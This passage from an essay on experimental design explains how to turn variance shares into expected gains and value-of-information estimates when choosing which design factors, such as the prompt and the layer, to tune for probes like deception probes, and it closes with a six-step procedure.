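### How better experiments answer these objections

Researchers can answer much of this criticism by limiting each factor to options that someone might use. Probst and colleagues suggest finding a factor's best value on each of many datasets and keeping the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those values. For the complexity penalty, this shrinks the range from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 0.008, which removes most of the bad configurations that would otherwise dominate the variance. A team working on a new kind of probe won't have 38 earlier searches to learn from, but it can at least exclude settings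 that obviously fail.

Researchers can also report the interactions, which are much easier to measure in machine learning than in human genetics. Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. They can't produce that table for complex human traits because they can't raise the same person in several environments. A team can produce an equivalent table with a full factorial experiment, training a probe with every combination of prompt and layer. The table covers only the tested combinations, but it shows where effects reverse among them.

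Lewontin also accepted that the analysis of variance can reveal functional relationships if the effects are additive. A team that repeats its runs can use the interaction terms to check this within the range it tested. His conclusion that the simple analysis has "no use at all" in human genetics therefore doesn't carry over to designed experiments.

Finally, researchers can run a second analysis among only the good configurations, which keeps terrible settings from distorting the results. Some of these configurations will have scored well by luck, so running a new experiment with a few options around the best configuration is safer than reanalyzing the top results of the old one.

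These changes make the shares more relevant, but a share still doesn't measure how much a design choice affects AUC or how much effort it would take to improve. A team needs to know both to decide what to work on.

### From shares to expected gains

A share can be converted into an estimate of how much a team would gain by testing several options and keeping the best. Suppose the effects of the options follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected gain over an average option from testing k of them is

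expected gain = σ × E[max of k]

where E[max of k] is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. If the total standard deviation of the outcome is s, a factor with a variance share of p has

σ = s × √p

Suppose AUC has a total standard deviation of 0.05. A factor with a 70% share, close to the prompt's share for deception probes, has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √0.70 = 0.042. Testing ten options would raise AUC by an expected 0.042 × 1.54 = 0.064. A factor with a 3% share has a standard deviation of 0.0087, so testing three options would raise AUC by an expected 0.007. The first factor has 23 times the share of the second but less than nine times the expected gain.

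Now suppose each option takes 10 units of effort to test for the first factor, perhaps because people have to write and check new training data, and 1 unit for the second. Testing the first factor takes 100 units and returns 0.0006 per unit. Testing the second takes 3 units and returns 0.0024 per unit, about four times as much.

The team should start with the factor that takes less effort, but it shouldn't ignore the first factor. If it has 103 units of effort available, it can work on both and gain about 0.071, as long as the effects are additive. The ratio is most useful when a team has more possible projects than it can do. It also changes as work continues. Raising the number of options for the first factor from ten to twenty would take another 100 units but add only 0.014.

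Noise reduces the gain, because the option with the highest score may not be the best one. If each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ_e, the expected real gain is

expected gain = σ² / √(σ² + σ_e²) × E[max of k]

The next table compares exact scores with scores that have an error of 0.02.

| | Factor with a 70% share | Factor with a 3% share |
|---|---|---|
| Options tested | 10 | 3 |
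| Total cost | 100 | 3 |
| Gain with exact scores | 0.064 | 0.007 |
| Gain per unit of cost | 0.0006 | 0.0024 |
| Gain with noisy scores | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| Gain per unit of cost | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |

Noise barely affects the gain from the first factor but removes more than half the gain from the second. The second factor's gain per unit of effort therefore falls from about four times the first's to less than twice. The best-scoring option for the second factor would also appear 0.018 better than average, about six times its real expected advantage. Running each of the three options four times would raise the real gain to 0.005, but it would take four times the effort and reduce the gain per unit to 0.0004, below that of the first factor.

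The formula also assumes that the team's current option is average. If that option is one standard deviation above average, testing ten new options for the first factor and switching only to a better one gains about 0.024 instead of 0.064. If it is the best available, the gain is zero. This is why a better default changed the tunability results so much.

Skewed results can also make the formula inaccurate. Suppose nine prompts produce an AUC of 0.80 and a tenth produces 0.50. Their standard deviation is 0.09, so the formula predicts that the best of the ten will beat the average by 0.14. The actual difference is 0.03, and a team already using one of the nine good prompts would gain nothing by switching. A plot of the individual results would make the outlier obvious.

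The team should use a corrected share or a variance component in these calculations. If the factor interacts strongly with others, the team should replace σ with the standard deviation between the factor's options when all other factors are held at their planned settings.

### The value of information

The expected gain is a simple case of a more general idea from decision theory. Information is valuable if it might lead someone to make a better choice. Let u(a) be the payoff from choosing option a, and let X be something uncertain. The expected value of learning X before choosing is

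value of X = E[max over a of E[u(a) | X]] − max over a of E[u(a)]

The first term is the average payoff when the decision-maker learns X and then chooses the best option. The second is the payoff from the best choice without knowing X. For ten untested prompts with the same expected AUC, the second term is the AUC of an average prompt, and the difference is exactly σ × E[max of 10]. If the scores are noisy, the difference becomes the value of sample information, which cannot exceed the value of knowing the answers exactly.

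*Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) recommended value of information as the measure of sensitivity for medical decisions. Earlier measures reflected only how likely the decision was to change, even though the change often makes little difference to the patient. The value of information equals the probability of a change multiplied by the average benefit when the decision changes.

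*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) calculates the value of learning the uncertain quantities in a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment appeared to be surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 weeks of survival after adjusting for quality of life. The original analysts had judged that five uncertain quantities could affect the decision, but Felli and Hazen found that learning any one of them exactly would be worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable single quantity to learn was one the analysts had not flagged, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone. Learning all the uncertain quantities would be worth about six weeks.

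*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar choice between three protection systems, such as flood defenses. System 1 is the cheapest and weakest, and system 3 is the most expensive and strongest. System 2 has the lowest expected total cost of construction and damage, so it is the best choice without further information.

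| Uncertain quantity | Chance that learning it changes the choice | Value of learning it (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of system 1 | 36% | 459,000 |
| Typical size of the load | 37% | 336,000 |
| Strength of system 2 | 7% | 81,000 |
| Cost per unit of failure | 1% | 2,000 |
| Strength of system 3 | 0% | 0 |

The first two quantities are almost equally likely to change the choice, but learning the strength of system 1 is worth over a third more because the average benefit of switching is larger. In both this example and the cancer example, the most valuable information is about an option the decision-maker would otherwise have rejected. Similarly, a team may learn more useful information by testing a promising alternative than by continuing to measure its current probe more precisely.

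Knowing the largest load that will occur would be worth even more, about 1.9 million euros, but nobody can learn it before building the system. Straub and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. A team planning experiments should make the same distinction. It can find out which prompt works best on average, but not exactly which conversations users will start next year.

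Variance shares correctly measure the value of information for one kind of decision, estimating a number under a squared-error penalty. Straub and colleagues show that a factor's first-order Sobol index then equals the value of learning that factor divided by the value of learning all the factors. The same result appears in mogp-emulator. Choosing a prompt or a layer is different because the team wants the highest score and gains nothing from predicting how badly the rejected options would score. Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, warns that variance in an output may not correspond to uncertainty about the best decision.

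Variance shares and the value of information often agree. When Straub and colleagues changed their example so that the designer could choose any strength, the Sobol indices ranked the three uncertain quantities in the same order as the value of information did. Variance shares are therefore a reasonable first screen, especially when a team can't yet describe its payoffs. The value of information becomes more useful once the team knows which decision it has to make.

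### A procedure for choosing what to work on

A team can combine these ideas in six steps.

1. List every design choice, its realistic options, its current setting and the cost of testing each option. Mark the choices that the team can't change, and decide whether the outcome will be a single result or an average.

2. Run a pilot to measure the noise. The team can repeat the current configuration about ten times with new seeds and new samples of test data. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The team should also run unfamiliar options once or twice to find any that are broken.

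3. Screen the choices with a small factorial design that keeps main effects separate from two-factor interactions. Keep a factor if either its main effect or one of its possible interactions is large. An expensive factor with no visible effect can wait, but a cheap one may still be worth a few runs.

4. Estimate the remaining effects in a larger crossed experiment with repeated runs. Report the corrected shares with intervals, the interactions and the differences in original units, then repeat the analysis around the best configurations.

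5. Calculate the expected gain per unit of cost, using both ends of each interval. The gain depends on the square root of the share, so a large share doesn't have to be very precise. In the example above, a share anywhere between 50% and 85% gives a gain of 0.054 to 0.071 from ten options. A small share needs more care, since an interval from 0% to 8% gives anything from no gain to 0.012 from three options.

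6. Compare the chosen configuration with the current one on data that played no part in the choice, and use new seeds. Probst and colleagues did this with their improved defaults by choosing them on 90% of the datasets and testing them on the rest. For one algorithm, a regression method called elastic net, the new defaults raised accuracy by 0.023 on the datasets used to choose them but by only 0.001 on the others. For support vector machines, an apparent improvement of 0.011 became a loss of 0.001.
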